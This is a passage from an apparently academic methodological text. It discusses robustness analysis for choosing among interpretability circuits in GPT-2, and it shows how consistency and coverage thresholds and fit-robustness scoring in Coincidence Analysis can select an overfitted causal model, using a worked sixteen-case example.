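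The same restriction applies to circuits. If five methods produce five circuits that all contain the same three heads, their agreement is evidence that those heads matter, but not that the rest of any one circuit is right.

### Agreement as a mark of what is real

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), Wimsatt extends Levins's idea from models to measurement, perception and experiment. He describes robustness analysis as four tasks: analyse several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something, find what stays the same across them, determine the limits within which it stays the same, and explain any cases where it changes.

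For Wimsatt, robustness is a criterion for what is real. People trust that a table is there because they see and feel its edges in roughly the same place, and few illusions could fool all the senses in the same way. He also warns of "illusory robustness," which occurs when researchers wrongly assume that their methods are independent.

Some kinds of agreement are better evidence than others that something exists. Eronen, in *Robustness and reality*, distinguishes Levins's comparison of models from Wimsatt's idea that a thing is accessible in several ways, and argues that the second, rather than the first, can justify believing that something exists. This seems right, since people can detect a table by both sight and touch, but nobody detects a fish by comparing three sets of equations about predators.

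James Woodward makes a similar division in *Some Varieties of Robustness* (2006). *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* adopts two of his terms, "inferential" for conclusions from a set of data and "derivational" for conclusions from models. The table adds measurement, which Woodward treats separately, and a possible counterpart for each kind in work on networks.

| Kind of agreement | What varies | What stays the same | Counterpart for networks |
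|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The procedure, and so the data | The thing measured | Testing curve detectors with photographs, synthetic shapes and hand-set weights |
| Derivational | The simplifying assumptions | A core assumption | Deriving one result from several simplified models of a network |
| Inferential | The analysis | The data | Changing the threshold for keeping a connection in a circuit |

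Agreement between measurements is usually the best evidence, because each procedure collects its own data and so can go wrong separately. Inferential agreement shows only that a conclusion doesn't depend on a particular choice of analysis. If the data are misleading, every analysis of them may be wrong in the same way.

Most comparisons of interpretability methods fall between measurement and inference. An analyst who tries zero ablation, average ablation and patching on GPT-2 disturbs the network in three ways, much like using three instruments. But they usually run all three on the same sentences and measure the effect by how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one. If every sentence mentions a shop, the three methods could agree on a head that responds to shops. Changing the sentences and the measure along with the method would make the comparison more like independent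 measurement.

### Whether agreement is evidence at all

The best-known attack on Levins is Orzack and Sober's *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993), which considers a group of models that all imply some result $R$. If one of the models is known to be true, $R$ must be true. If all of them are known to be false, their agreement doesn't make $R$ true. If nobody knows whether any of them is true, $R$ remains unproven. Levins called his models lies, so his method seems to fall under the second case. Orzack and Sober object that he was trying to learn about the world by comparing models with each other, without looking at the world.

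Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that they had left out the part that the models share. Call that part $C$, and call the simplifications that differ between models $V_1$, $V_2$ and so on. If $C$ together with $V_1$ implies $R$, and $C$ together with $V_2$ implies $R$, and so on for the rest, then

$$C \text{ and } (V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or } V_3 \dots) \text{ implies } R$$

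If the list of simplifications covers every admissible possibility, $C$ implies $R$ by itself. If it doesn't, a wider range of simplifications still gives more reason to think that $C$ usually leads to $R$. Levins added that scientists use observation both to choose the core and the plausible simplifications and to test what the core predicts.

His reply works, but it means that agreement between models supports only the conditional "if $C$, then $R$", and somebody still has to find out whether $C$ is true. Orzack and Sober were right on the narrower point that agreement alone can't establish $R$.

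In a recent version of the objection, McLoone, Orzack and Sober (2025) argue that a derivation is a matter of logic, and that a perfect reasoner learns nothing from being told a logical truth. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that real modellers aren't perfect reasoners, and don't know which assumptions a result needs before they do the mathematics. Deriving the result from a new combination of assumptions should make them more confident in each assumption they used, and less confident that the ones they left out were necessary. When someone showed that the poison result holds even if prey can hide, modellers learned that it hadn't depended on prey being exposed, and so had more reason to attribute it to the way the two populations affect each other.

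Lehtinen accepts that this isn't evidence from observation, but it can strengthen such evidence indirectly, by showing that a prediction depends on the same assumptions as another result that observation has already supported. Ablation and patching are experiments on the network, so their results are observations, and Orzack and Sober's objection has much less force against agreement between the two methods. The methods could still share an error, which is the bigger worry for circuits. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to a critic of robustness, argues that high overall confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent, but that small gains in confidence don't.

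### When methods disagree

Jacob Stegenga raises a more practical problem in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009). Methods often don't agree. One may support a hypothesis while another counts against it, or their results may be so different in kind that nobody can say whether they agree. Stegenga argues that there is no general rule for weighing such evidence, so advice to look for agreement is least useful in these cases, which are where scientists most need help.

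Independent measurements of how fast the universe is expanding give different values, a well-known problem in cosmology called the Hubble tension. Forgione (2025), in *The Disunity of Robustness*, applies the accounts of robustness given by Levins, Woodward and Weisberg to this problem and finds that they justify conflicting views on whether the cause is measurement error or new physics. So people who accept robustness analysis can still disagree about what to conclude when methods give different results.

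Wimsatt's fourth task, explaining the failures, is a partial reply. He gives the example of satellite pictures of Mars. Scientists added many pictures together to remove random noise and make anything that stayed in place clearer. This kept only what the pictures had in common, so it also removed Deimos, a moon of Mars, which was never in the same place twice. The scientists knew that Deimos was there, so they changed the program to track it.

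An analysis could miss GPT-2's backup heads, which take over when someone switches off the name mover heads, in the same way. Several methods that disturb one head at a time might all make a backup head look unimportant, and only a method that first disables the name movers would show that it matters. An analyst who sided with the majority would drop the backup heads, but investigating why the last method disagreed would reveal how the network compensates for damage. Investigating disagreements doesn't fully answer Stegenga, because sometimes nobody can find the reason. The analyst should then report that the methods disagree and not claim robustness.

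### When one method is much better than the others

In *Seeing Things* (2014), Robert Hudson argues that scientists rely less on agreement between methods than philosophers think, preferring one method they know to be reliable, and that they are right to do so. One of his cases is the mesosome, a structure that microscopists saw inside bacteria for years before concluding that their sample preparation had produced it. On Hudson's account, they settled the question by working out which ways of preparing samples were reliable, and the number of methods that showed a mesosome mattered little.

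The arithmetic supports Hudson. A single method that is right 99 per cent of the time is more reliable than the three 80-per-cent methods above, even when all three agree. If the 99-per-cent method places a head in the circuit and two of the 80-per-cent methods exclude it, the first result gives odds of 99 to 1 that the head belongs, and the other two together give odds of 16 to 1 that it doesn't. Combining them leaves an 86 per cent chance that the head belongs. Counting methods without considering how reliable each one is gives the wrong answer in cases like this.

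It is hard to know which method is the 99-per-cent one. Hudson's microscopists knew a lot about what chemicals do to cells, but interpretability researchers usually have no such knowledge, and they rarely know the right answer for any real network. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this the ground-truth problem. They make agreement between methods one criterion for trusting an explanation. Because all the methods may give the same wrong explanation, they first require each method, used alone, to give consistent explanations across closely related cases.

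That requirement can rule out unstable methods, but a method can be consistently wrong. Researchers can find out how often a method is right only by testing it on cases where the answer is already known. Until they do, relying on agreement between several methods of unknown quality is probably better than trusting one of them.

### Simplicity and unification

Someone who distrusts both fit and agreement could prefer the simplest explanation. The Akaike score supports this choice, at least when the explanations have adjustable parameters, because extra parameters make it easier to fit noise. A simpler explanation that fits nearly as well will therefore probably predict better.

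This is harder to apply to circuits. Chen and colleagues found two sets of connections in GPT-2, one smaller than the other, but training doesn't guarantee that the network uses the smaller one. Simplicity can also mislead. In Wang and colleagues' toy model, which has two identical circuits side by side, the simplest sufficient explanation includes only one circuit and leaves out half the mechanism.

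A better reason to care about simplicity is that people have to understand the explanation. Schuster and Boge describe a trade-off in which the most faithful explanation is a complete description of the network, which nobody could follow, and every simplification loses some faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression, since a good explanation uses regularities to say a lot in a few words. But they note that being short isn't enough, because a compressed computer file isn't easier to understand than the original.

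Wimsatt argues that economy can make a theory less reliable, because removing "redundant" assumptions tends to leave fewer, longer derivations of each conclusion. Suppose each step in a derivation has a 5 per cent chance of error. A ten-step derivation will be free of errors with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent. With three independent derivations of the same length, the chance that at least one is sound is $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 94 per cent.

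Unification is another possible tie-breaker. The philosopher Philip Kitcher held that explanations give understanding by showing that many different phenomena follow a few common patterns. On this view, an account of the naming task whose heads also explain how GPT-2 copies repeated sequences is better than a rival whose heads explain nothing else. This has some appeal because each additional task also tests the account. But a network may solve similar-looking tasks in different ways, and an analyst who insists on a common pattern will then impose one. Schuster and Boge mention the information bottleneck, a general theory of how deep networks learn that turned out to apply to only a limited class of them.

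Both criteria are best used only to break ties that remain after everything else has been considered. Simplicity is a good reason to use one explanation over another when writing for people, but only a weak reason to think the explanation is true.

### Combining fit and agreement

Fit and agreement have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both. Choosing by agreement alone favors vague claims. Every method will agree that "some attention heads matter in the naming task", but an explanation limited to this claim explains almost nothing. It will also fail any reasonable test of fit, since it doesn't specify which heads to keep. Choosing by fit alone favors explanations that capture noise. Comparing methods can expose this if they don't all capture the same noise.

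One way to combine them is to set a minimum level of fit, discard everything below it, and choose among the rest by agreement. Suppose an analyst has three circuits and has checked each one's main claims with four methods (the numbers are invented):

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Methods that support its main claims |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 1 of 4 |
| B | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| C | 60% | 4 of 4 |

An analyst who considers only fit will choose A. Considering only agreement leaves B and C tied, but if the analyst also requires a fit of at least 85 per cent, C is ruled out and B is chosen.

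Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to how the analyst ablates the rest of the network. If a different but equally defensible ablation would move the scores by ten points, the six-point gap between A and B is very weak evidence about which circuit is right, and ignoring it loses little. If the scores barely move, the gap deserves more attention, and the analyst should find out what A captures that B doesn't.

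An analyst could instead combine fit and agreement into one weighted score. That avoids a sharp cut-off, but someone has to decide how many points of faithfulness one more supporting method is worth, and there's no obvious answer. It would also let agreement make up for a circuit's terrible fit. A minimum fit avoids these problems, but the analyst still has to choose it. They should do so before seeing which circuit it favours, and then check whether the winner changes at 80 or 90 per cent. In the example, B wins at all three levels, but a minimum of 95 per cent would leave only A.

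The combined rule suits someone who wants to know how the network works. Someone who only needs to predict the network's output on familiar inputs can keep choosing by held-out fit. An engineer who plans to disable part of the network should also run the experiment that separates the surviving circuits before relying on any of them.

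## How causal models built from noisy data overfit

The danger of choosing a model by its fit is easiest to see in data small enough to count by hand. Configurational causal modelling often uses such data. This family of methods infers which combinations of factors are sufficient and necessary for an outcome. Each row of the data table is a case, such as a hospital, a country or a protest movement, and each column records whether a factor or the outcome was present.

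The best-known of these methods is Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in 1987 and which has thousands of published applications. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner introduced a related method, Coincidence Analysis (CNA), in 2009, and health researchers increasingly use it. QCA models one outcome at a time, while CNA can model several at once and so find causal chains.

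### Joint causes and alternative causes

Both methods look for causes that work only in combination (conjunctural causes) and for different causes that can produce the same outcome (alternative causes). *cna*, the guide to the CNA software (Baumgartner and Ambühl 2025), illustrates both kinds of cause with a psychological theory of "flow", or complete absorption in an activity. The theory holds that people experience flow when their skills and the challenge are both high or both low.

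Now take four people, one for each combination of high or low skill and high or low challenge. One of the two highly skilled people experiences flow, and so does one of the two unskilled people. Skill is therefore uncorrelated with flow, even though it helps cause flow. A method that looks for correlations between pairs of variables will miss skill as a cause. CNA and QCA avoid this by testing combinations of variables.

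In the notation of these methods, $\ast$ means "and" and $+$ means "or". The model $A + B \ast C$ for an outcome $E$ means that $A$ brings about $E$ without help from $B$ or $C$, and that $B$ and $C$ together also bring it about.

### Why redundant factors have to go

A factor is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome is present whenever the factor is. Sufficiency is a pattern in the data and need not involve causation. If $A$ is sufficient for $E$, then so is $A$ together with any other factor, however irrelevant. A necessary factor need not be a cause either. The street gets wet whenever it rains, so a wet street is necessary for rain but doesn't cause it.

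CNA therefore follows a theory of causation, going back to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, in which a cause has to make a difference. A combination of factors is minimally sufficient if it is sufficient for the outcome but would not be if any factor were dropped. A list of alternatives is minimally necessary if at least one is present whenever the outcome is, but this would not hold if any alternative were dropped. A model can be read causally only if it meets both conditions.

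A factor survives this pruning only if the data contain what Baumgartner and Ambühl call a difference-making pair. For $A$ in the model $A + B \ast C$, this would be two cases without $B \ast C$, one with both $A$ and $E$ and one with neither. A single pair is enough to keep a factor in the model, so one bad record can keep a factor that doesn't belong there.

Inferring that a factor has no effect because the model omits it is much weaker, since the data may lack the pair of cases that would have revealed the effect. A factor that looks necessary to the model can also become redundant once someone measures another factor, so reading the model causally always assumes that unmeasured causes didn't vary in a misleading way.

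QCA is less strict about redundancy, since its users can choose "conservative" or "intermediate" solutions that keep some redundant factors. Methodologists disagree about whether that is legitimate. According to the University of Bergen's *New publication of the CNA group*, some think QCA should look for causes in Mackie's sense, while others think it should look for a more substantial kind of sufficiency.

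### Consistency and coverage

Real data rarely contain perfect sufficiency or necessity, because people make recording errors and unmeasured causes interfere. Ragin therefore introduced two measures of how nearly a model achieves them. Let $X$ stand for the proposed causes, $Y$ for the outcome, and $n$ for a number of cases. Then

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{n(X \text{ and } Y)}{n(X)} \qquad\qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{n(X \text{ and } Y)}{n(Y)}$$

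Consistency is the share of cases with the proposed causes that show the outcome, so it measures sufficiency. Coverage is the share of cases with the outcome that have the proposed causes, so it measures necessity. In machine learning, these measures are called precision and recall, respectively.

The analyst sets a threshold for each measure, usually between 0.7 and 1, and CNA then builds models in four stages:

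1. It lists the possible outcomes and the possible causes of each. The analyst can rule some out, for instance because they happened too late.
2. It tests each factor's presence and absence for sufficiency and keeps whatever reaches the consistency threshold. It then tests pairs, then triples and so on, skipping any combination that contains one it has already kept.
3. It tests whether any condition it kept reaches both thresholds alone. It then joins conditions with "or", first in twos and then in threes, again without extending anything that has already passed.
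4. If there are several outcomes, it joins their models together and removes any redundancy this creates.

CNA starts with small combinations of factors and stops as soon as one passes, so it never includes a factor that it could have dropped while still meeting the thresholds. But which factors count as redundant depends on those thresholds.

### One wrong record among sixteen

Suppose that $E$ occurs whenever $A$ holds, or whenever $B$ and $C$ both hold. A fourth factor, $D$, has no effect. An analyst observes each of the sixteen combinations of the four factors once, but wrongly records that $E$ was absent in the case with $A$ and $D$ but neither $B$ nor $C$. The last two columns show whether each model's proposed causes are present.

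| $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $D$ | Recorded $E$ | $A + B \ast C$ | $A \ast B + A \ast C + A \ast (\text{not } D) + B \ast C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0 (error)** | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
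| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | | | **Total** | **9** | **10** | **9** |

The true model's causes are present in ten cases, and $E$ is recorded in nine of them. The false model's causes are present in exactly the nine cases where $E$ is recorded.

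| Model | Cases with its causes | Of these, cases with $E$ | All cases with $E$ | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9/10 = 0.9 | 9/9 = 1 |
| False | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9/9 = 1 | 9/9 = 1 |

With both thresholds at 1, CNA returns only the false model for $E$. That model includes $D$ because the cases in the seventh and eighth rows differ only in $D$, and $E$ is recorded only in the one where $D$ is absent. The error has therefore created a difference-making pair for an irrelevant factor. It has done the same for $B$ and $C$, which is why the false model also requires other factors alongside $A$ that aren't needed.

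Removing redundancy can't repair the false model, because it has no redundant parts. Dropping any factor from one of its four conditions would make that condition cover a case without $E$, and dropping any whole condition would leave a case with $E$ unexplained. The procedure is supposed to exclude irrelevant factors, but it keeps one here because it treats the incorrect record as evidence.

But nothing in the table marks the seventh row as an error. If $D$ really did block $A$ when $B$ and $C$ were absent, the longer model would be correct. To prefer the simple model, the analyst has to think that a recording error or interference from an unmeasured cause is more likely than an exception that affects only one combination out of sixteen. That is usually reasonable for data about hospitals or protest movements, but less obviously so for data from a well-controlled experiment.

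### Thresholds that are too high or too low

With lower thresholds, CNA accepts models that some cases contradict. The table shows what it returns for $E$ from the sixteen cases at different settings.

| Consistency threshold | Coverage threshold | Models returned for $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $A \ast B + A \ast C + A \ast (\text{not } D) + B \ast C$ |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $A \ast B + A \ast C + A \ast (\text{not } D) + B \ast C$ |
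| 0.85 | 0.85 | $A + B \ast C$ |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | $A$ |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | $A + B$, and also $A + C$ |

In the second row, CNA misses the true model, even though that model has a consistency of 0.9, because CNA applies the consistency threshold to each condition as well as to the whole model. Seven of the eight cases with $A$ also have $E$, so $A$ alone has a consistency of only 0.875. CNA rejects it and searches for longer combinations that pass, which leads it back to $D$.

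With both thresholds at 0.85, the analyst gets the right answer. If the coverage threshold drops to 0.75, CNA never adds $B \ast C$, because $A$ alone accounts for seven of the nine cases with $E$ (0.78). If the consistency threshold drops to 0.7 instead, $B$ and $C$ each pass without the other, since each has a consistency of 0.75. CNA then returns two models, each of which leaves out one of the true causes.

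The models from the low settings are incomplete, but they aren't false in the way the overfitted model is. In CNA, $A + B$ means that $A$ and $B$ are both relevant to $E$ and belong to different causal paths. $B$ may still need a partner that the model leaves out. Every causal claim in $A + B$ is also in the true model, so $A + B$ is a submodel of it. Setting the thresholds too high risks asserting false causes, while setting them too low mostly risks leaving out parts of the true model, although very low thresholds can also let in spurious causes.

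In practice the analyst doesn't know the true model, so they can't tell which setting is right. Baumgartner and Ambühl suggest 0.75 or 0.8 for both thresholds if the analyst wants to use only one setting. They also advise preferring a simpler model with lower fit when the extra fit requires a much more complex one. Here the true model contains three factor values, while the false one contains eight and gains only 0.1 in consistency. But simplicity alone would favour $A$, which contains only one.

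Standard QCA returns the false model for these data at every usual consistency threshold. It applies the threshold to complete combinations of all the factors, and the combination in the seventh row occurs once, without $E$. The consistency of that combination is therefore 0, so it fails at any threshold above 0.

### Maximising fit

Higher consistency and coverage scores are usually better, and *Optimizing Consistency and Coverage in Configurational Causal Modeling* (Baumgartner and Ambühl 2021) gives a procedure for calculating the best scores that any model of the data could reach, before building one. The procedure groups cases that are alike in everything except possibly the outcome. If all the cases in a group have the same outcome, the best model must match it. If the outcomes differ, no model can match them all, so the procedure tries both outcomes for that group. It then calculates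 consistency and coverage for each combination of outcomes across the groups and discards every combination that another one beats.

One of their examples has eleven cases of social movements trying to change policy in the United States. Three cases lacked strong protest, favourable public opinion and powerful allies, yet policy changed in two of them. A model that predicts no change for these three cases can reach a consistency of 1 but a coverage of only 0.5, which is what the published model scored. A model that predicts change for them can reach a consistency of 0.8 and a coverage of 1. Standard QCA finds nothing better than the published model at the usual consistency thresholds, but CNA finds a model with these scores when the analyst sets the consistency threshold to 0.75 and the coverage threshold to 1.

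Baumgartner and Ambühl say that their procedure is for seeing which well-fitting models are available, "not for blindly maximizing model fit". They accept that the best-fitting model may be overfitted or conflict with what researchers already know. Fit should decide between models only when they do equally well in other respects.

The sixteen cases show why the warning is needed. No two of them have the same values of $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, so each group contains one case and therefore only one outcome. A model with perfect scores must then exist, whether or not the records are correct. Here that model is false, so choosing the model with the highest score leads to the wrong one.

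The false model no longer fits perfectly if the analyst observes each combination twice, giving 32 cases, and again makes one error. The two cases with $A$ and $D$ but neither $B$ nor $C$ then have different outcomes, so no model can score perfectly on both consistency and coverage. The true model has a consistency of 19/20 and a coverage of 1, while the false model has a consistency of 1 and a coverage of 18/19. If the overall score is the product of the two, the true model scores slightly higher, at 0.950 against 0.947. But if the analyst makes the same mistake both times, the false model fits perfectly again.

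Maximising fit can also show that an analysis is worthless. Baumgartner and Ambühl reanalysed a study of 142 women who had received a prenatal diagnosis of trisomy 21, the cause of Down syndrome. The original researchers used age, existing children, earlier abortions and the stage of pregnancy to explain why some women ended the pregnancy. Their model scored 0.98 on consistency and 0.70 on coverage. The model with the best overall score had 0.89 and 1, but its causes were "older or not older", which is true of everybody. Since 127 of the 142 women ended the pregnancy, predicting this for all of them fits better than any real explanation. Baumgartner and Ambühl conclude that the data don't support the published causal claims.

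### Attempts to improve the measures

That example points to a fault in consistency itself. If nearly every case has the outcome, nearly any proposed cause will be followed by it. De Souter (2024), in *Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods*, traces the fault to cases with neither the proposed causes nor the outcome, which the standard measures ignore. She compares two invented companies in which researchers want to explain why employees are motivated:

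| | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Causes present, motivated | 100 | 100 |
| Causes present, not motivated | 10 | 10 |
| Causes absent, motivated | 100 | 100 |
| Causes absent, not motivated | 1 | 100 |
| Consistency | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Contrapositive consistency | 0.09 | 0.91 |

In company 1, 91 per cent of the employees with the proposed causes are motivated, compared with 99 per cent of those without them. The causes seem, if anything, to reduce motivation, but their consistency is high. De Souter therefore adds a measure she calls contrapositive consistency, the share of cases without the outcome that also lack the proposed causes. It relies on the logical equivalence of "if $X$, then $Y$" and "if not $Y$, then not $X$". A matching measure, contrapositive coverage, is the share of cases without the proposed causes that also lack the outcome.

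De Souter tested the new measures on data from 50,000 randomly generated causal structures. She deleted 20 to 50 per cent of the possible combinations, replaced 5 to 30 per cent of the cases with impossible ones, and made the outcome occur in 60 to 90 per cent of cases. A model counted as correct if it made no false causal claims. Models that passed both the new and the old measures were correct far more often than the rest, and almost always correct when the share of cases with the outcome was at least as high as the consistency threshold. However, at many settings few runs produced any such model, so an analyst who insisted on one would often have to discard correct models. She also advises setting the consistency threshold slightly above the share of cases that have the outcome.

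In the same year, Swiatczak and Baumgartner (2024) used simulations to study unbalanced data in their own right, in *Data Imbalances in Coincidence Analysis*. De Souter and Baumgartner (2025), in *New sufficiency and necessity measures for model building with Coincidence Analysis*, then went further and replaced the measures that CNA uses to build models. Their adjusted version of consistency gives contrary cases more weight when the outcome is common and less when it is rare:

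$$\text{adjusted consistency} = \frac{n(X \text{ and } Y)}{n(X \text{ and } Y) + \dfrac{n(Y)}{n(\text{not } Y)} \times n(X \text{ without } Y)}$$

If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated, the adjusted measure equals one half, however common the outcome is. Ordinary consistency would equal the share of cases with the outcome, which could be 0.95. Company 1 scores 0.35 on the adjusted measure and company 2 scores 0.85. The model that is true of every woman in the trisomy study scores exactly 0.5.

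De Souter and Baumgartner compared several pairs of new measures on data from 1,000 random structures, with nine data sets for each. The best pair improved the overall quality of CNA's models by more than 20 per cent over the standard measures. It combined adjusted consistency with a version of contrapositive coverage that also allows for how common the outcome is. The study is a preprint and covers only factors that are either present or absent. The gain comes mainly from unbalanced data. When 30 to 70 per cent of cases have the outcome, all the pairs perform about equally well.

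These measures can stop a common outcome from making weak evidence look strong, but they can't be used to detect a wrong record, so they don't solve the problem in the sixteen-case example. The data there are already well balanced, since nine of the sixteen cases have $E$. More importantly, all the measures subtract points only for cases that contradict a model, and no case contradicts the false model. It therefore scores 1 on every measure, while the true model's adjusted consistency falls to 0.875.

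### When several models fit equally well

Even perfect data can leave more than one model standing. Baumgartner and Ambühl give an example in the CNA guide with three factors and an outcome $D$:

$$(\text{not } A) \ast B + A \ast (\text{not } B) + B \ast C$$
$$(\text{not } A) \ast B + A \ast (\text{not } B) + A \ast C$$

The first two conditions in each model cover every case in which exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is present. The last condition matters only when $A$, $B$ and $C$ are all present, and then $B \ast C$ and $A \ast C$ both hold. The models therefore give the same result in all eight possible cases, and both score 1 on consistency and coverage. Their causal claims still differ, since only one model pairs $C$ with $B$. As with the two XOR formulas, someone would have to look at what happens between the causes and the outcome to tell them apart.

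Model ambiguity is a form of underdetermination in which several models fit the data equally well at one setting. For one data set that comes with the CNA software, the guide reports 416 models at the default limit on complexity and 2,860 when the analyst raises the limit slightly. Baumgartner and Ambühl consider a result this ambiguous no more informative than finding no model at all.

A few tied models can still be informative, because the analyst can report what they have in common. In the three-factor example, both models imply that $A$ without $B$ is one cause of the outcome and that $B$ without $A$ is another. In another of the guide's data sets, eight models share two causes and differ on the rest. Knowledge of individual cases or of the order of events can sometimes eliminate a candidate. Baumgartner and Ambühl want researchers to report any ambiguity that remains, so that readers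 can judge how much confidence the conclusions deserve and other researchers can design studies to resolve it.

The sixteen cases also produce ties. With a consistency threshold of 0.9 and a coverage threshold of 0.85, CNA returns three models:

$$A \ast B + A \ast C + B \ast C$$
$$A \ast B + A \ast (\text{not } D) + B \ast C$$
$$A \ast C + A \ast (\text{not } D) + B \ast C$$

The three models each have a consistency of 1, a coverage of 8/9 and six factor values, so neither fit nor simplicity can separate them. The only complete condition they share is $B \ast C$, which is a true cause. But a majority vote would also keep the irrelevant $D$, which appears in two of the three. All three come from the same threshold setting and must accommodate the same bad record, so analysts who want to rank models by agreement need to compare results from other thresholds as well.

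## Scoring causal models by agreement across settings

An analyst who doesn't know which consistency and coverage thresholds are right can try many and look for causal claims that recur. Parkkinen and Baumgartner (2023), in *Robustness and Model Selection in Configurational Causal Modeling*, turned this idea into a score called fit-robustness. It measures how much a model's causal claims agree with those of other models inferred from the same data at different thresholds. Before the article first appeared online in 2021, methodologists had recommended robustness for choosing models but had no computable measure of it.

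According to *Visualizing frscore results, part 1*, a 2022 post about the software that calculates the score, a model that treats noise as a cause should turn up only at particular settings and contain claims that few other models share. The score depends on this assumption. If it holds, such a model would get a low score even if it fits the data perfectly.

### The procedure step by step

The software is an add-on to the CNA package called frscore. Parkkinen, Baumgartner and Ambuehl (2025), in *Calculate the Fit-Robustness of CNA-Solutions*, set out how it works:

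1. The analyst chooses a range of thresholds and a step size. By default the thresholds run from 1 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, which gives four values for consistency, four for coverage and 16 pairs.
2. The software runs CNA on the same data at every pair and puts all the resulting models into one pool. A model that CNA returns at five settings goes in five times.
3. It compares the different models in the pool. If one is a submodel of another, each gains a point for every copy of the other.
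4. It adds two points for every further copy of the model itself, because every model counts as both a submodel and a supermodel of itself. (A supermodel is the more detailed model of the pair.)
5. It normalises the scores and ranks the models.

If the pool contains $n_m$ copies of model $m$, then

$$\text{score}(m) = \sum_{k \text{ related to } m} n_k + 2(n_m - 1)$$

where the sum covers every other model $k$ that is a submodel or supermodel of $m$.

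The default normalisation divides every score by the highest one, so the top model gets 1 even if the pool contains very little agreement. The alternative divides by the highest score any model could have reached if all models of equal complexity were identical and every simpler model were a submodel of every more complex one. This better reflects the overall level of agreement.

Scoring every model in a large pool takes too long, so by default the software scores at most 50 different models, keeping the most frequent ones at each level of complexity. In one of the manual's examples, on biodiversity conservation in Costa Rica, CNA returns 217 models and the default settings leave most of them unscored.

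### Compatible claims instead of identical models

Models from different thresholds are rarely identical, because lower thresholds let CNA drop factors. Requiring identical models would therefore count a short model and a longer version of it as a disagreement.

Two models that include different factors don't necessarily disagree. *Quantifying the quality of configurational causal models* (Baumgartner and Falk 2024) explains that every CNA model implicitly leaves room for further causes, so omitting a factor doesn't imply that it is irrelevant. A model therefore agrees with a more detailed one if it can be produced just by deleting parts of the detailed one. For example, $A \ast B$ is a submodel of $A \ast B \ast D$ and of $A \ast B + D$. It isn't a submodel of $A + B$, because no deletion turns "A or B" into "A and B".

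The software originally checked for this by comparing the formulas as written, which is called a syntactic test. That works for models with one outcome but can fail for causal chains. *frscore 0.3.1*, a post announcing a new version of the software in March 2023, gives two models that the syntactic test gets wrong. Writing $\leftrightarrow$ between causes and their outcome, they are:

$$(A + B \ast D \leftrightarrow C) \ast (C \leftrightarrow G)$$
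$$(A + B \ast D \leftrightarrow C) \ast (C + D \leftrightarrow G)$$

Deleting one $D$ from the second model produces the first, so the syntactic test treats them as compatible. But suppose that $A$ is absent and $D$ is present:

| $B$ | $C$ | $G$ in the first model | $G$ in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first model, adding $B$ brings about $G$, so $B$ is an indirect cause of $G$. In the second, $G$ is present with or without $B$ because $D$ is enough by itself, so $B$ is not an indirect cause of $G$.

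The causal submodel test, which the software now uses by default, finds the conflict by substitution. It takes the causes of $G$ in the second model, $C + D$, and replaces $C$ with its own causes. This gives $A + B \ast D + D$, which reduces to $A + D$ because $D$ alone covers every case with $B \ast D$. $B$ drops out, so the second model contains no claim that $B$ matters for $G$.

The syntactic test also makes the opposite mistake. It rejects $A + B \leftrightarrow E$ as a submodel of $(A + B \leftrightarrow C) \ast (C + D \leftrightarrow E)$, although the short model only leaves out the intermediate step $C$. The causal test accepts this submodel but would reject $A + C \leftrightarrow E$, because that model treats $A$ and $C$ as alternative causes of $E$, whereas $A$ causes $C$ in the longer model.

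According to *frscore 0.3.1*, switching to the new test changed the scores only slightly in trials. The new test is still an approximation. If a formula can be simplified in several ways, the software picks one at random, so the result can occasionally change between runs. For models with causal loops, the software uses the syntactic test instead, partly because nobody has settled what it would mean for a model with a loop to agree with one without.

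### Scoring the sixteen cases

The sixteen-case example in the last section has only one outcome, so both tests give the same answers. The true model is $A + B \ast C$. The false model, $A \ast B + A \ast C + A \ast (\text{not } D) + B \ast C$, fits the data perfectly because it fits the one wrong record. With thresholds of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, CNA analyses the data nine times:

| Consistency threshold | Coverage threshold 1 | Coverage threshold 0.9 | Coverage threshold 0.8 |
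|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False model | False model | Three tied models |
| 0.9 | False model | False model | Three tied models |
| 0.8 | True model | True model | True model |

The three tied models are those from the end of the last section, each of which is the false model without one of its four conditions. The pool therefore contains four copies of the false model, three of the true model and two of each tied model, or 13 in all.

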